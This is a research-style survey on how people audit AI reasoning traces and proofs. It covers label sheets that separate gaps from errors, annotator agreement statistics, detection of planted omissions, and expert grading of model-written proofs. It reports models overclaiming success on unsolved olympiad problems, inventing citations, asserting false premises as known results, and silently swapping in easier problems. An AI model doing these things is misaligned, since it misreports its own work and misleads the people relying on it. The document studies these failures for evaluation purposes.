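Most projects have more than one person read each trace. At least three people without specialist knowledge labelled each BIG-Bench Mistake trace, and the majority label was used. Pham and colleagues had two annotators label each trace independently, and a fifth person settled disagreements after talking to both. TrajAudit also used two independent annotators, and a third settled disagreements. Hard2Verify had one round of labelling followed by three rounds of review. On average, each solution took 90 minutes to label and 63 minutes to review.

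Zheng and colleagues began with three annotators per solution and added up to two more until three agreed on the location of the first error. They discarded solutions on which three never agreed, about 30% in total. This makes the remaining labels more trustworthy, but it may remove solutions with omissions more often than solutions with incorrect steps. Annotators can all see that a proof lacks a case and still disagree about whether the fault lies in the step that introduces the cases or in the conclusion.

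They also discarded solutions that had a wrong final answer but in which annotators found no faulty step. These made up less than 1% of the total, so the effect on the dataset is small, but they would be among the first traces to reread in an audit of omissions.

Disagreements can also show that a guideline is unclear. For *ARBOR* (2026), which presents a method for locating failures in long traces, four researchers judged whether the steps it flagged were really faulty, with "undecided" as an option. *ARBOR* examined 12 cases in which one annotator had rejected the method's verdict, and attributed three of them to how the annotator defined the failure. A majority vote would have settled such cases without revealing that people were using different definitions. An audit can keep this information by storing each annotator's original label as well as the final one.

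### A label sheet that separates gaps from errors

These problems suggest a sheet with two parts. In the first, annotators label each step as correct, a justification gap or incorrect. In the second, they check the trace against a list of the rules that the task requires. Someone has to write this list before reading the trace, because a fluent trace can make it hard to think of what is missing. For the $85 trace, the steps would look like this:

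| Step | Text | Label | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first bag costs $40. | Correct | |
| 2 | The second costs $45. | Correct | |
| 3 | Together that is $85. | Correct | |
| 4 | Answer: $85 | Incorrect | Rule C is missing |

The list of rules would look like this:

| Required rule | Use in the trace |
|---|---|
| A. The first bag costs $40 | Step 1 |
| B. The second bag costs $45 | Step 2 |
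| C. An overweight bag costs $100 extra | Missing, which makes step 4 incorrect |

The sheet records one omission and one resulting wrong answer. The list has an entry for the missing rule, so annotators do not need to find a line in the trace to mark as wrong.

Annotators can also use the "cause" column to record the source of an inherited error. For the $115 total in the misstated surcharge trace, they would enter the $30 charge. They can label every step this way, and anyone counting independent mistakes can leave out the steps with inherited errors.

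For a justification gap, annotators write the missing lines in the same column or note that they could not supply them. A trace that gives only the total of $185 would get one gap, with the three fees as the lines to add. Recording three missing rules would be misleading because the amount is right, even though the trace states none of the rules.

A list of required steps is easy to write for a problem about an airline's fees, but harder for a proof, because two valid proofs of the same theorem may use different lemmas. For a proof, the list should include only what every solution has to do, such as cover all the cases in the problem, and annotators have to judge the rest step by step.

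## How reliable are the human checkers?

A label sheet that separates incomplete steps from incorrect ones is useful only if different people fill it in the same way. Researchers usually check this by having two or more annotators label the same traces independently, then measuring how often they agree. But annotators can agree and still be wrong, for instance if they all overlook the same missing rule. To find out how often people miss faults, researchers plant some in traces and measure how often readers notice them.

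### Cohen's kappa

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of steps to which both annotators give the same label. This share can be misleading because annotators who label at random will still agree some of the time. If two annotators each call 90% of steps correct and choose those steps at random, they will agree on about 82% of all steps.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

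Chance agreement is how often the annotators would agree if they assigned labels at random but used each label as often as they actually did. Kappa is 1 if they always agree and 0 if they agree only as often as they would by chance.

Suppose two annotators, A and B, label 100 steps as correct, incomplete or incorrect:

| | B: correct | B: incomplete | B: incorrect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: correct | 60 | 6 | 0 | 66 |
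| A: incomplete | 6 | 8 | 4 | 18 |
| A: incorrect | 0 | 4 | 12 | 16 |
| Total | 66 | 18 | 16 | 100 |

The checkers agree on 60 + 8 + 12 = 80 of the 100 steps. Chance agreement is 0.66² + 0.18² + 0.16², or about 0.49, so kappa is (0.80 − 0.49) / (1 − 0.49), or about 0.61.

If the organisers merge "incomplete" and "incorrect" into a single label, "faulty", as some of the datasets described above do, the eight steps that one annotator called incomplete and the other called incorrect become agreements. Observed agreement rises to 0.88, chance agreement to 0.55, and kappa to about 0.73.

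The annotators haven't become better at recognising omissions. All 20 of their original disagreements involved the label "incomplete". B gave the same label to only 8 of the 18 steps that A called incomplete, compared with 12 of the 16 that A called incorrect. Kappa for "incomplete" against all other labels is just 0.32. A binary scheme can therefore hide disagreement about incompleteness, so an audit of omissions should report agreement for each label separately.

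### Krippendorff's alpha

Cohen's kappa is designed for two annotators who have both labelled every step. Krippendorff's alpha extends the idea to any number of annotators, including ones who skipped some steps. It uses disagreement instead of agreement:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

Researchers calculate the expected disagreement by pooling everyone's labels and finding how often two labels drawn at random would differ. They can also give some disagreements more weight than others, such as a split between "correct" and "incorrect" over one between "correct" and "incomplete". If all disagreements count equally, alpha for the 100 steps is also about 0.61.

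Both measures can be low even when annotators agree on most steps, if one label is much more common than the rest. Suppose two annotators agree that 92 of 100 steps are correct and 2 are faulty, and disagree on the other 6, with each marking 3 of them as faulty. They agree on 94% of steps, but kappa is only 0.37. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026), in which language models did the labelling, therefore relies mainly on Gwet's AC1, which is less sensitive to uneven labels. In this example, AC1 is 0.93.

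For an audit of rare faults, the low kappa seems like the more useful number. The two annotators called eight steps faulty between them but agreed on only two, so a developer would get quite different lists of faulty steps from them.

### How well do annotators agree?

People can agree almost perfectly on simple tasks. *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* reports alphas from 0.979 for sorting words to 0.998 for tracking shuffled objects in BIG-Bench Mistake, whose annotators stopped at the first faulty step. The researchers chose these tasks because mistakes in them were likely to be unambiguous. Even omissions are fairly easy to spot in word sorting, because the question lists every word the trace must include.

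Agreement can also be high on longer traces. ReasoningFlow, by Lee and colleagues, presents a scheme for annotating the structure of traces. Four of the paper's authors labelled 31 traces, with two people on each, and reached an alpha of 0.885 for the type of each step and 0.919 for the links between steps. But the labels covered what each step does, such as planning or drawing an inference, not whether it is correct or complete. The annotators also knew the scheme well and worked from the same division into steps, so outside annotators might agree less.

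Even so, some steps were ambiguous. One sentence in a trace identified Z as a midpoint and proposed using the midpoint formula to locate X. One annotator labelled it as reasoning and another as planning. Anyone looking for gaps would have to make a similar decision, because inferences need proof, unlike plans.

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, tested agreement on something closer to completeness. Before planting faults in model-written explanations, they needed to confirm the originals were sound. Two annotators independently checked 800 explanations for omissions, contradictions, hallucinations (invented details) and steps in an incoherent order. The annotators agreed 96.6% of the time, with a kappa of 0.87.

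This agreement is impressive, but a model had already screened the explanations, and the annotators were authors who knew the definitions well. Most of their remaining disagreements were about borderline omissions. *Does Accuracy Equal Evidence?* (2026) similarly reports that most disagreements between a human annotator and a model involved traces that missed a key derivation step, took an unsupported shortcut or did not fully justify a correct answer.

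Chu and colleagues' results seem to show the opposite. Their annotators disagreed about whether a step was sound in 22.9% of responses, but about whether the trace was complete in only 5.0%. However, the annotators judged completeness once per response and soundness at every step, and one disputed step made the whole response count as disputed. The questions were also short and came with all the evidence. When both annotators agreed that a step was unsound, they gave the same reason only 82.0% of the time (an alpha of 0.754).

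Annotators often agree that a trace contains an error but disagree about where it is. In a pilot for *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), which covers difficult physics questions, pairs of annotators agreed 85.9% of the time on whether a trace contained an error. They chose the same first faulty step only 43.4% of the time, and steps no more than one apart 64.3% of the time. Under the final guidelines, annotators do not treat a plausible claim as false just because its proof is missing. This avoids some arguments about gaps in the reasoning, but the labels don't record those gaps.

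Agreement may be lowest when annotators have to judge how the evidence fits together. In *BrainTRACE* (2026), two reviewers rated the quality of model reasoning about brain scans at each of six stages. Their weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that gives partial credit for similar scores, was between 0.65 and 0.94 for the first five stages but only 0.31 for the last, in which the model combined its findings. The exact values are uncertain because there were only 60 ratings across all six stages. The drop still makes sense, because a reviewer can compare a single finding with the scan but has to decide for herself which findings a conclusion should have mentioned.

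In *General Purpose Verification for Chain of Thought Prompting* (2024), eight annotators judged whether steps were relevant, mathematically accurate and consistent with earlier steps. Agreement varied widely, and the researchers suspected that the annotators had different reasoning styles. The three criteria covered all but 2% of the errors that annotators marked. This doesn't show that omissions are rare, because the annotators were judging steps that the model had written and weren't asked separately about missing ones.

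Not every study reports a figure that corrects for chance. In their study of logic puzzles, Mukhopadhyay and colleagues report raw agreement of 89% to 93% between pairs of annotators. They told annotators who were unsure about a step to mark it as an error if it seemed "questionable or insufficiently justified". This rule probably made the annotators agree more often, but it may also have led them to mark acceptable shortcuts as errors.

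### Do readers notice what is missing?

In their main experiment, Park and colleagues tested whether ordinary readers notice omissions. They used 400 scenarios from MORALISE, a benchmark of moral situations, each with an image and a short text. The benchmark labels each situation acceptable or unacceptable. For every scenario, they prepared one explanation that reached the benchmark's verdict and one that reached the opposite verdict.

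They left some explanations intact and planted one fault in each of the others:

- For an omission, they deleted a sentence that the verdict depended on and edited the sentences around it so that the text still read smoothly.
- For a contradiction, they rewrote a sentence to deny its main claim, so that it conflicted with an earlier one.
- For a hallucination, they added a plausible detail that neither the image nor the text supported.

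Two annotators checked 120 of the altered explanations and found the intended fault in 95.8% of them. The researchers also varied the tone, using words such as "might" in some explanations and "definitely" in others.

Eight hundred people recruited online each saw one explanation. They said whether the reasoning contained "a factual or logical error", then rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with the verdict and whether they would trust the system to make similar judgements.

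| Planted fault | Reported an error | Agreement with verdict | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Omission | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Hallucination | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

About six in ten readers missed the omissions, compared with about three in ten for contradictions and for hallucinations. Some readers who reported an error probably hadn't noticed the planted one, because 15.5% of readers reported an error in explanations that had none. Compared with that baseline, planting an omission raised the share of readers who reported an error by 24 percentage points, a contradiction by 54 and a hallucination by 51.

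Readers also reported more errors when the verdict was wrong according to the benchmark. In those cases, 48% reported an error in explanations with an omission, and 27% reported one in intact explanations. When the verdict was right, the figures were 31% and 4%. Many readers seem to have treated a verdict they disagreed with as an error in the reasoning. An omission raised the share reporting an error by 21 points when the verdict was wrong and by 27 points when it was right, so the higher detection rate for wrong verdicts does not show that people were reading more carefully.

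Park and colleagues write that omissions left agreement and trust "largely unchanged", though their statistical model estimates small drops of 0.22 points in agreement and 0.37 in trust. Contradictions and hallucinations lowered trust more, by 0.90 and 1.01 points. Across all three faults, readers who reported an error gave an average trust rating of 1.99, while those who missed it gave 3.12, close to the 3.23 for intact explanations. Agreement and trust were strongly correlated (r = 0.82), which suggests that people judged the system largely by whether they agreed with its verdict.

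The most worrying outcome is that a reader misses a fault and then relies on the answer. In 27.5% of the trials with omissions, the reader reported no error but gave a score of at least 5 for agreement or trust, compared with 14.5% for contradictions and 13.0% for hallucinations. A second table in the paper gives higher rates for omissions, 42% when the verdict was right and 35% when it was wrong, which cannot average to 27.5%. Omissions have by far the highest rate in both tables, but the size of the effect is unclear.

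Readers were also less likely to report errors when an explanation sounded more confident. They reported errors in 50.4% of hedged explanations, 47.0% of neutral ones and 40.5% of confident ones, while their agreement and trust barely changed. The effect of a confident tone was largest for omissions.

These results may understate how well people can find omissions. The question was about "a factual or logical error", and someone could notice a missing premise without considering it either kind of error. The researchers also suggest that readers may have filled in a missing premise because it seemed too obvious to state. They put the same question to language models, and when they gave a model judge definitions of the three faults, it detected 79% of omissions instead of 31%, with no more false alarms. They didn't try this with people, but a clearer question might help people too.

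The participants were also untrained, saw only one explanation each and had no list of what it should contain. An annotator with such a list should do better, so the experiment is stronger evidence about people who read a trace to decide whether to trust an answer than about such annotators. It also concerned moral judgements, and people may disagree about which premises those need, whereas a missing baggage charge is much less debatable.

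Omissions may also be the most common of the three faults. Park and colleagues had GPT-5.2 judge explanations that six models wrote for 200 scenarios, and it found omissions more often than contradictions or hallucinations. They write that omissions account for 56% to 68% of the explanations. In a smaller test, however, the judge found a fault of any kind in only 23% of GPT-5.2's own explanations, so the 56% to 68% may be a share of the faults rather than of the explanations.

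### Does the way a trace is presented help?

A clearer layout might help if people overlook things in plain text. Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, gave 125 students solutions to school mathematics problems in one of four formats. Each student judged ten solutions. One was correct, and the other nine each contained a different type of error, including a missing step.

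Students who read plain text judged 73.5% of solutions correctly and identified the exact faulty step 66.1% of the time. With an interactive graph of the calculation, those figures rose to 85.6% and 85.2%. The graph seems to have helped people find errors overall, but the differences between formats were not statistically significant for any single type of error, including missing steps.

Nine of the ten solutions were wrong, so a student who rejected all of them would have scored 90%, more than the average for any format. The students did not know how many were wrong, but the imbalance makes it hard to tell careful readers from suspicious ones. Finding the faulty step is a better measure, because a student can't do that by rejecting every solution. When a step was missing, though, students had to guess which of the written steps the researchers had marked as wrong.

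*Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) compared six formats. Its 50 participants saw a mix of sound traces and traces with a planted error.

| Format | Preferred overall | False alarms on sound traces | Found the faulty step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 6.0% | 12.5% | 60.0% |
| Plain chain of thought | 22.0% | 7.7% | 95.5% |
| One of several chains, chosen by majority vote | 0.0% | 12.5% | 73.2% |
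| A plan, then its execution | 26.0% | 19.2% | 57.1% |
| A series of subproblems | 22.0% | 20.8% | 90.5% |
| A reusable template, then its application | 14.0% | 17.4% | 52.2% |

Most people preferred a plan followed by its execution, but that format was among the worst for finding errors. Lim and colleagues conclude that people's preferences are a poor guide to which format helps them check a trace. This seems plausible, but the samples were small. Each participant saw each format only once in this part of the study, so the false-alarm rates of 7.7% and 20.8% probably represent about 2 people out of 26 and 5 out of 24.

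Lim and colleagues also planted only wrong calculations and wrong premises. Participants who found a fault could label it a "missing reasoning step", but that label was never correct. The study therefore can't show which format makes omissions easier to notice. A plan might be more useful for this, because a reader could compare it with the steps that follow.

A different part of the study is more relevant to omissions. Participants chose the step that led most directly to the answer and the step that introduced an important fact, rule or check. They agreed little on either the first choice (alphas of 0.11 to 0.37) or the second (0.05 to 0.48). Readers who can't agree on which written steps are important will probably also disagree about which missing steps are.

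Human checkers may read traces in different ways. In *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), some participants said they first considered whether the plan was reasonable, some looked for key assumptions and results, and some watched for repetition as a sign that the model was struggling. Some also used web searches or their own knowledge to check claims. Participants complained of abrupt jumps between steps. An audit can make checkers more consistent by specifying what to check and in what order.

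### Do people know when a trace has gaps?

Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, asked people how complete traces seemed, rather than testing whether they could find planted faults. The traces came from data for training small models to answer questions about overlapping events, such as where else a man worked while employed at a certain university. The researchers divided 100 participants into four groups, and each group rated five examples of one kind of trace. One of the statements they rated from 1 to 5 was that there were "no major gaps or missing reasoning steps".

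DeepSeek R1's full traces scored 3.33. Explanations that another model wrote afterwards scored 4.26, summaries of the R1 traces scored 4.54, and short traces that the researchers generated with fixed rules scored highest, at 4.72. Participants also found the full traces much more mentally demanding than the other kinds.

The checkers' ratings can't be a reliable measure of completeness, because summaries scored higher than the original traces despite leaving material out. The short traces also had gaps. In the university example, the trace states that the man's two jobs overlapped and that he worked at a museum from 1964 to 1975, but it omits that he was at the university from 1965 to 1966, which the reader needs to know to check the overlap.

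Participants may have been rating how easy the trace was to follow. Readers can easily get lost in a long trace with false starts, and may then think that a step is missing. A short, fluent trace gives little sign that anything is missing. The full traces were the most useful for training in most of the experiments, so Bhambri and colleagues recommend separating the traces that train a model from the explanations that people read. Auditors should ask annotators to name the missing step instead of rating how complete a trace feels.

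### How many traces does an audit need?

Even if annotators made no mistakes, an audit would have sampling error. If 14 of 30 randomly chosen traces leave out a required rule, the observed rate is 47%, but another 30 traces from the same model could easily give a different rate.

A confidence interval shows how large this uncertainty is. If auditors drew many samples and calculated a 95% interval for each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. The Wilson interval is a good choice for small samples. For an observed proportion p in n traces, its limits are

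[p + z²/(2n) ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For 14 traces out of 30, this gives a range from about 30% to 64%. The model might omit a rule in fewer than a third of its traces or in nearly two thirds. With 140 out of 300, the observed rate would be the same, but the interval would narrow to between 41% and 52%.

The Wilson interval is also useful when an audit finds no omissions. If none of 30 traces has one, the interval still extends from 0% to 11%. A simpler formula that uses only p(1 − p)/n would give an interval from 0% to 0%, which would wrongly imply that the model never omits a rule.

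These calculations assume that the traces are independent. Steps from the same trace usually aren't independent, because a model that misunderstands the question may make several related mistakes. Labelling ten steps in each of 30 traces therefore provides less information than labelling 300 steps from different traces. Chu and colleagues allowed for this when calculating intervals for their agreement figures by repeatedly drawing random samples of whole questions, keeping each question's three responses and all their steps together.

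The interval also applies only to the kind of traces the auditor sampled, so it gives little information about ordinary use if a project picked mostly traces with wrong answers.

### Correcting for missed omissions

Annotators who miss omissions make a model look better than it is, and false alarms make it look worse. An auditor who knows how often each error happens can correct the count of omissions.

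Two rates are needed. Sensitivity is the share of incomplete traces that annotators label incomplete, and specificity is the share of complete traces that they label complete. The observed rate combines real omissions that they found with false alarms:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving this for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

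Suppose annotators label 20% of traces incomplete, with a sensitivity of 0.6 and a specificity of 0.95. The estimated true rate is (0.20 − 0.05) / (0.60 − 0.05), or about 27%. Out of 1,000 traces, about 273 would be incomplete. The annotators would label 200 traces incomplete, 164 correctly and 36 wrongly, and would miss 109 that are incomplete.

The correction makes the estimate less precise. If the 20% came from 100 traces, its Wilson interval would run from about 13% to 29%. Correcting both ends widens the range to 15% to 43%, even if the auditor knows the sensitivity and specificity exactly.

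Auditors have to estimate those rates too. They can mix in some traces with a required step deleted and some they know are complete, without telling the annotators which is which. If annotators find 18 of 30 planted omissions, the estimated sensitivity is 0.6, with an interval from 0.42 to 0.75. With the other numbers unchanged, the corrected rate could be anywhere from 21% to 40%. Planted omissions may also be easier or harder to notice than the ones models produce, so auditors should try to imitate real examples.

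A second annotator can catch omissions that the first one misses. If two people each have a sensitivity of 0.6 and miss omissions independently, at least one of them will notice 84% of omissions. In practice they will probably miss many of the same ones, especially where a reader can easily supply the missing rule. Counting every trace that either person labels incomplete will also produce more false alarms, so someone needs to review the traces on which the two disagree.

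The correction works badly when annotators can barely tell complete traces from incomplete ones. Park and colleagues' untrained readers had a sensitivity of 0.394 for omissions and reported errors in 15.5% of intact explanations. If readers with those rates labelled 20% of traces incomplete, the corrected estimate would be 19%, but if they labelled 25% incomplete, it would more than double, to 40%. An auditor using these readers would need roughly five times as many traces to match the precision of annotators with a sensitivity of 0.6 and a specificity of 0.95. Training the readers to use a list of required rules would probably be cheaper than having them label the extra traces.

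## Are the faults in written proofs mostly gaps or mostly errors?

Mathematical proofs are the clearest test of whether models tend to omit steps or make errors. A proof has to be correct and justify its claims, and mathematicians have long graded both. A proof that skips its main step fails even if the theorem is true, whereas a model can get a baggage bill right by luck.

Experts have graded well over a thousand proofs by language models, but none of the audits cleanly separates gaps from errors in its counts, mainly because the graders' categories mix the two. Failed proofs seem to contain plenty of both, and some apparent gaps turn out to involve a false claim.

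### A proof may differ from the trace behind it

A reasoning model usually searches for a proof in its trace, then writes up the result for a reader. The write-up may omit a case that the model checked in the trace, or it may use the phrase "by a standard argument" where the model tried several arguments and none worked. A gap in the written proof therefore doesn't show whether the model found the missing argument.

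Most audits of proofs cover only the write-up. Guo, Liu and colleagues (*Mathematical Proof as a Litmus Test*, 2025) had annotators ignore everything before the marker that ends a model's thinking, partly because some companies hide that text.

The graders in these audits were mostly experts. Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026) point out in *Not All Proofs Are Equal* that experts can fill in omitted steps themselves, so the graders may have accepted steps where a student would see a gap.

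### How the olympiad scale treats gaps and errors

In mathematical olympiads, graders score each solution from 0 to 7. A complete proof gets 7, and a flawed or unfinished one gets partial credit for significant progress. Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) used this scale in *Proof or Bluff?* to grade models on the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. The competition doesn't publish a marking scheme, so they wrote their own.

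The first problem gives two positive integers, k and d. It asks for a proof that for every large enough odd number n, all the digits of nᵏ in base 2n are greater than d. If n is 5 and k is 2, for example, nᵏ is 25 and the base is 10, so the digits are 2 and 5. The scheme awards points for four parts of the argument:

| Part of the proof | Points |
|---|---|
| Find a formula for each digit | 1 |
| Rewrite the formula in a form that is easy to bound | 3 |
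| Prove a lower bound for each digit | 2 |
| Show how large n must be, and that nᵏ has at most k digits | 1 |

Suppose a solution does all of this but assumes the number of digits without proving it. The claim is true and takes one line to prove: nᵏ is less than (2n)ᵏ, which is the smallest number with k + 1 digits in base 2n. The solution loses one point for this justification gap. A solution that proves the number of digits but allows values of n that are too small also loses one point, in this case for an error.

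A solution can lose more points than that for a gap. It could lose three points for asserting the rewritten formula without deriving it, or for deriving it wrongly. The score depends mainly on which part of the argument failed, so a 4 out of 7 doesn't show whether the rest was missing or wrong.

### Olympiad proofs in 2025

Petrov and colleagues tested 11 models, which attempted each problem four times. The prompt told them not to skip important steps. Four people with experience of national olympiad teams or team selection graded the solutions, two working independently on each.

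Among the models released before the problems became public, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest, averaging 10.3 points out of 42, or just under 25%. A May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 later scored 30%. Seven of the 11 models scored below 5%. Models have since become far stronger and have solved major open problems. In May 2026, for example, an OpenAI model solved an 80-year-old problem set by Paul Erdős (Castelvecchi, 2026, *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test*).

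The scores are out of date, but the types of fault are still informative. Graders recorded the first fault in each failed solution and put it in one of four classes:

- Logic: a fallacy or an unjustified leap.
- Assumption: an assumption that is unproven or incorrect.
- Creativity: a strategy that could not work.
- Algebra or arithmetic: a serious miscalculation.

Logic faults were the most common. Petrov and colleagues also noticed that models, especially OpenAI's o3-mini, often treated crucial steps as trivial. But the logic and assumption classes each include both gaps and errors, so the counts don't show which were more common. Recording only the first fault also means that an early gap can hide a later error.

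One of o3-mini's geometry solutions shows why gaps and errors are easy to confuse. It relied on an unstated assumption that a certain point lay outside a circle. A grader might see this as a missing justification, but the assumption is false, so the step is an error.

Models rarely warned readers about such problems. Human contestants usually know whether they have solved a problem, but the models almost always claimed to have solved it. The notable exceptions were two attempts by o3.

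On one problem, all four of Gemini 2.5 Pro's solutions cited works that the graders could not find. An invented citation leaves a step without support, but the cited result may still be true.

### Ten types of fault

Guo and colleagues used finer categories. They collected 200 proof problems, from middle school to university level, and gave them to ten models. The best, a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, proved 59.5% of them, and four models proved 15% or fewer. Another version of Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the proofs and could assign several fault types to each one. The last column below gives the result of the repair test for each of their ten types.

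| Type | Example | Gap or error? |
|---|---|---|
| Logic violation | Subtracting one inequality from another | Error |
| Over-generalisation | Checking n = 1, 3 and 5, then claiming the result for every n | Error |
| Circular reasoning | Using the conclusion as a premise | Error |
| Invalid construction | Defining f(x) = 1/x for all real numbers, including 0 | Error |
| Transformation error | Proving "A implies B" instead of "A if and only if B" | Either |
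| Wrong division | Dividing a proof into cases that miss a possibility | Either |
| Hidden assumption | Differentiating a function known only to be continuous | Either |
| Boundary neglect | Ignoring the endpoints of an interval | Either |
| Vague argument | "The series obviously converges" | Gap, if the claim is true |
| Incomplete proof | Proving that a condition is sufficient but not that it is necessary | Gap |

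The most common faults were logic violations, hidden assumptions, vague arguments and incomplete proofs. Of these, only logic violations are always errors, so gaps may well have been more common than errors in this study.

The judge probably overcounted gaps. It sometimes called a proof incomplete because the model had used an unfamiliar theorem without proving it, even when the theorem was real and the model had used it correctly. Human annotators checked 240 of the proofs and mostly agreed with the judge, but they only marked each proof as a pass or a fail, so their agreement is weak evidence that the judge chose the right types of fault.

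Guo and colleagues also tested whether models could fill their own gaps. They told three models to make every step rigorous and to prove any non-trivial theorem they used. Doubao-1.5-thinking-pro improved from 24.5% to 28.0%, but o4-mini fell from 21.0% to 20.5% and DeepSeek-R1 from 37.0% to 32.5%.

If models could usually have supplied the missing arguments but left them out, this instruction should have helped more. It seems more likely that they often had no argument to add. But each model tried each problem only once per prompt, so differences of a few percentage points could be due to chance.

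### Graduate and university proofs

In *GTBench*, Nader, Aljabea and colleagues (2026) tested five models on graph theory, the study of networks of points and lines. Their benchmark includes 11 graduate-level proofs. Three people experienced in grading graduate mathematics compared every answer with a reference solution, without knowing which model had written the answer.

With a plain prompt, GPT-5 got 81% of the proofs right according to the human graders and 82% according to a model judge. The human graders' figures for the other four models ranged from 0% to 21%.

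Graders gave each failed proof one fault type. The model might have invented a theorem, chosen the wrong method, made an error while using the right method, or stopped before reaching a conclusion. Nader and colleagues call the last type "incomplete reasoning", but it is a much narrower category than gaps in general. Graders have no obvious label for a proof that reaches its conclusion but skips a crucial step, and may call the skipped step an error in using the method.

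Errors in using the right method were the most common fault overall, but incomplete reasoning was the main fault on a problem about finding odd cycles (closed loops with an odd number of lines) in a highly connected graph. The models seemed to identify the right lemma but didn't finish constructing the four cycles the proof needed.

GPT-5 failed only about two of the 11 problems, so the results can't show whether the strongest model's faults were mostly gaps.

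The abstract of *GTBench* reports Cohen's kappas of 0.48 to 0.83 "across human pairs", in a sentence about disagreement between people and the model judge. The detailed results show that this range covers only pairs of human graders, but combines two prompts. The three pairs had kappas of 0.57, 0.69 and 0.77 with the plain prompt, and 0.48, 0.52 and 0.83 with a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning. Agreement between a human grader and the model judge ranged from 0.48 to 0.64. All these figures measure agreement on whether a proof was correct, not on whether a failed proof was incomplete.

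*QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger audit. Five models attempted 272 university-level problems from ten fields, and 48 experts spent over 1,000 hours grading the results. Two experts graded each problem where possible, and a third settled disagreements.

The grading scale runs from 0 to 1. A proof with only minor faults in exposition gets 0.9, which is a pass. A proof that is mostly sound but has a "fatal" logical gap gets 0.75, and one with a fundamental logical failure gets 0.25. The experts passed 67.7% of the proofs overall and 86.4% of those by Gemini 3.0 Pro, the best model.

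This scale measures how serious a fault is, not whether it is a gap or an error. Gonzalez and colleagues give the example of a proof scored 0.75 that confuses pointwise convergence with uniform convergence. The functions xⁿ, for x from 0 up to but not including 1, converge to zero pointwise but not uniformly, because they shrink more and more slowly as x gets closer to 1. A proof that infers uniform convergence from pointwise convergence therefore contains an invalid step, even if the grader calls it a gap.

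Gaps could also lower a score as much as errors. Graders often deducted 0.5 to 0.75 when a model skipped the core of a derivation or assumed without justification that an object was finite. In complex analysis, however, they tended to accept unstated steps in standard calculations, so what counted as a gap varied by field, even within one audit.

In some fields, models had high average scores but lower pass rates. In analysis, for instance, they often averaged about 0.88. Gonzalez and colleagues conclude that many failed proofs were sound apart from a few subtle faults. This leaves open whether those faults were omissions or false steps.

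### Research problems in First Proof

The First Proof project tests AI systems on problems mathematicians have solved but not yet published. In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) released the first ten questions in February 2026. The project didn't formally grade the answers it received, but the mathematicians who set the questions published comments on what AI systems had got wrong in tests.

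From these comments, Banerjee and Bhattacharjee (2026), in *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics*, derived four types of failure:

- Citation fabrication: the model invents a paper or a result.
- Premise smuggling: it asserts an important claim as background knowledge, with no proof or citation.
- Silent reformulation: it solves an easier problem and presents this as the answer to the original one.
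- Compatibility gap: it gets each local step right but never shows that the pieces fit together.

One question, for example, was about smoothing a surface with corners. The model proved that each corner could be smoothed separately but didn't check that the smoothings were compatible. This is a serious gap, because a global argument is most of what the question required.

Banerjee and Bhattacharjee then audited eight proofs that Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote for three of the questions. They confirmed no invented citations but found at least one smuggled premise in every proof.

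Some of these premises were false. One question asked whether a probability distribution from physics and a shifted copy of it agree on which events have probability zero, which they do not. In one answer, Gemini claimed that the original distribution agrees in this sense with a simpler one, and called this "a fundamental result in constructive field theory". The rest of the proof followed correctly from this claim, but it is false in the three-dimensional case the question was about.

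Two of the three questions had yes-or-no answers, and all five proofs for those questions reached the wrong answer. Adding lines can't make a proof of a false statement sound, so each of the five must contain an incorrect step. At least five of the eight proofs therefore failed because of an error, even though the label "premise smuggling" suggests a missing argument.

These results may not apply to stronger models, since Gemini 2.5 Flash was weaker than the models in First Proof's own tests. Banerjee and Bhattacharjee also chose the three questions because the comments on them described invented citations or premises slipped in without justification.

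Auditors can't rely on telltale wording to find smuggled premises. An automatic search for phrases such as "well-known" and "standard argument" led to them in only four of the eight proofs. In the others, Gemini typically used a real theorem or formula where it didn't apply.

In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) gave ten new problems to four AI systems and recruited 30 expert referees, chosen with help from the problems' authors. At least two referees read each of the 39 solutions without knowing which system had written it. An editorial board then rated each solution as essentially flawless, needing minor revisions, needing major revisions, or rejected.

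Referees were sometimes unsure whether a gap or an error was minor. The organisers told them to call it minor if they would trust a mathematician in the field to fix it without anyone checking the correction. This rule is practical for a journal, but it puts easily filled gaps and easily corrected errors in the same category. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* reports that some answers fell right on the threshold.

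Seven of the ten problems were solved by at least one system. The best system, ProofCouncil, in which several models check and improve one another's work, solved six. *ProofCouncil* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, tested on its own, solved four.

The referees often made the same complaint: solutions covered routine steps in great detail but glossed over the hardest ones. Some solutions said that a key claim followed from "standard arguments", and others cited papers that did not contain the result. Individual reports show how differently such faults can turn out:

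- In one solution, a referee noted an unclear step, which on further analysis followed immediately from a textbook formula. This was a small gap.
- Another solution attributed two key lemmas to the literature, where they don't seem to appear. The referees found a counterexample to one of them, so at least that lemma was an error.
- A third solution contained both kinds of fault. Half of it relied on a theorem that did not apply, and the other half needed an explicit construction but gave only a vague idea of one.

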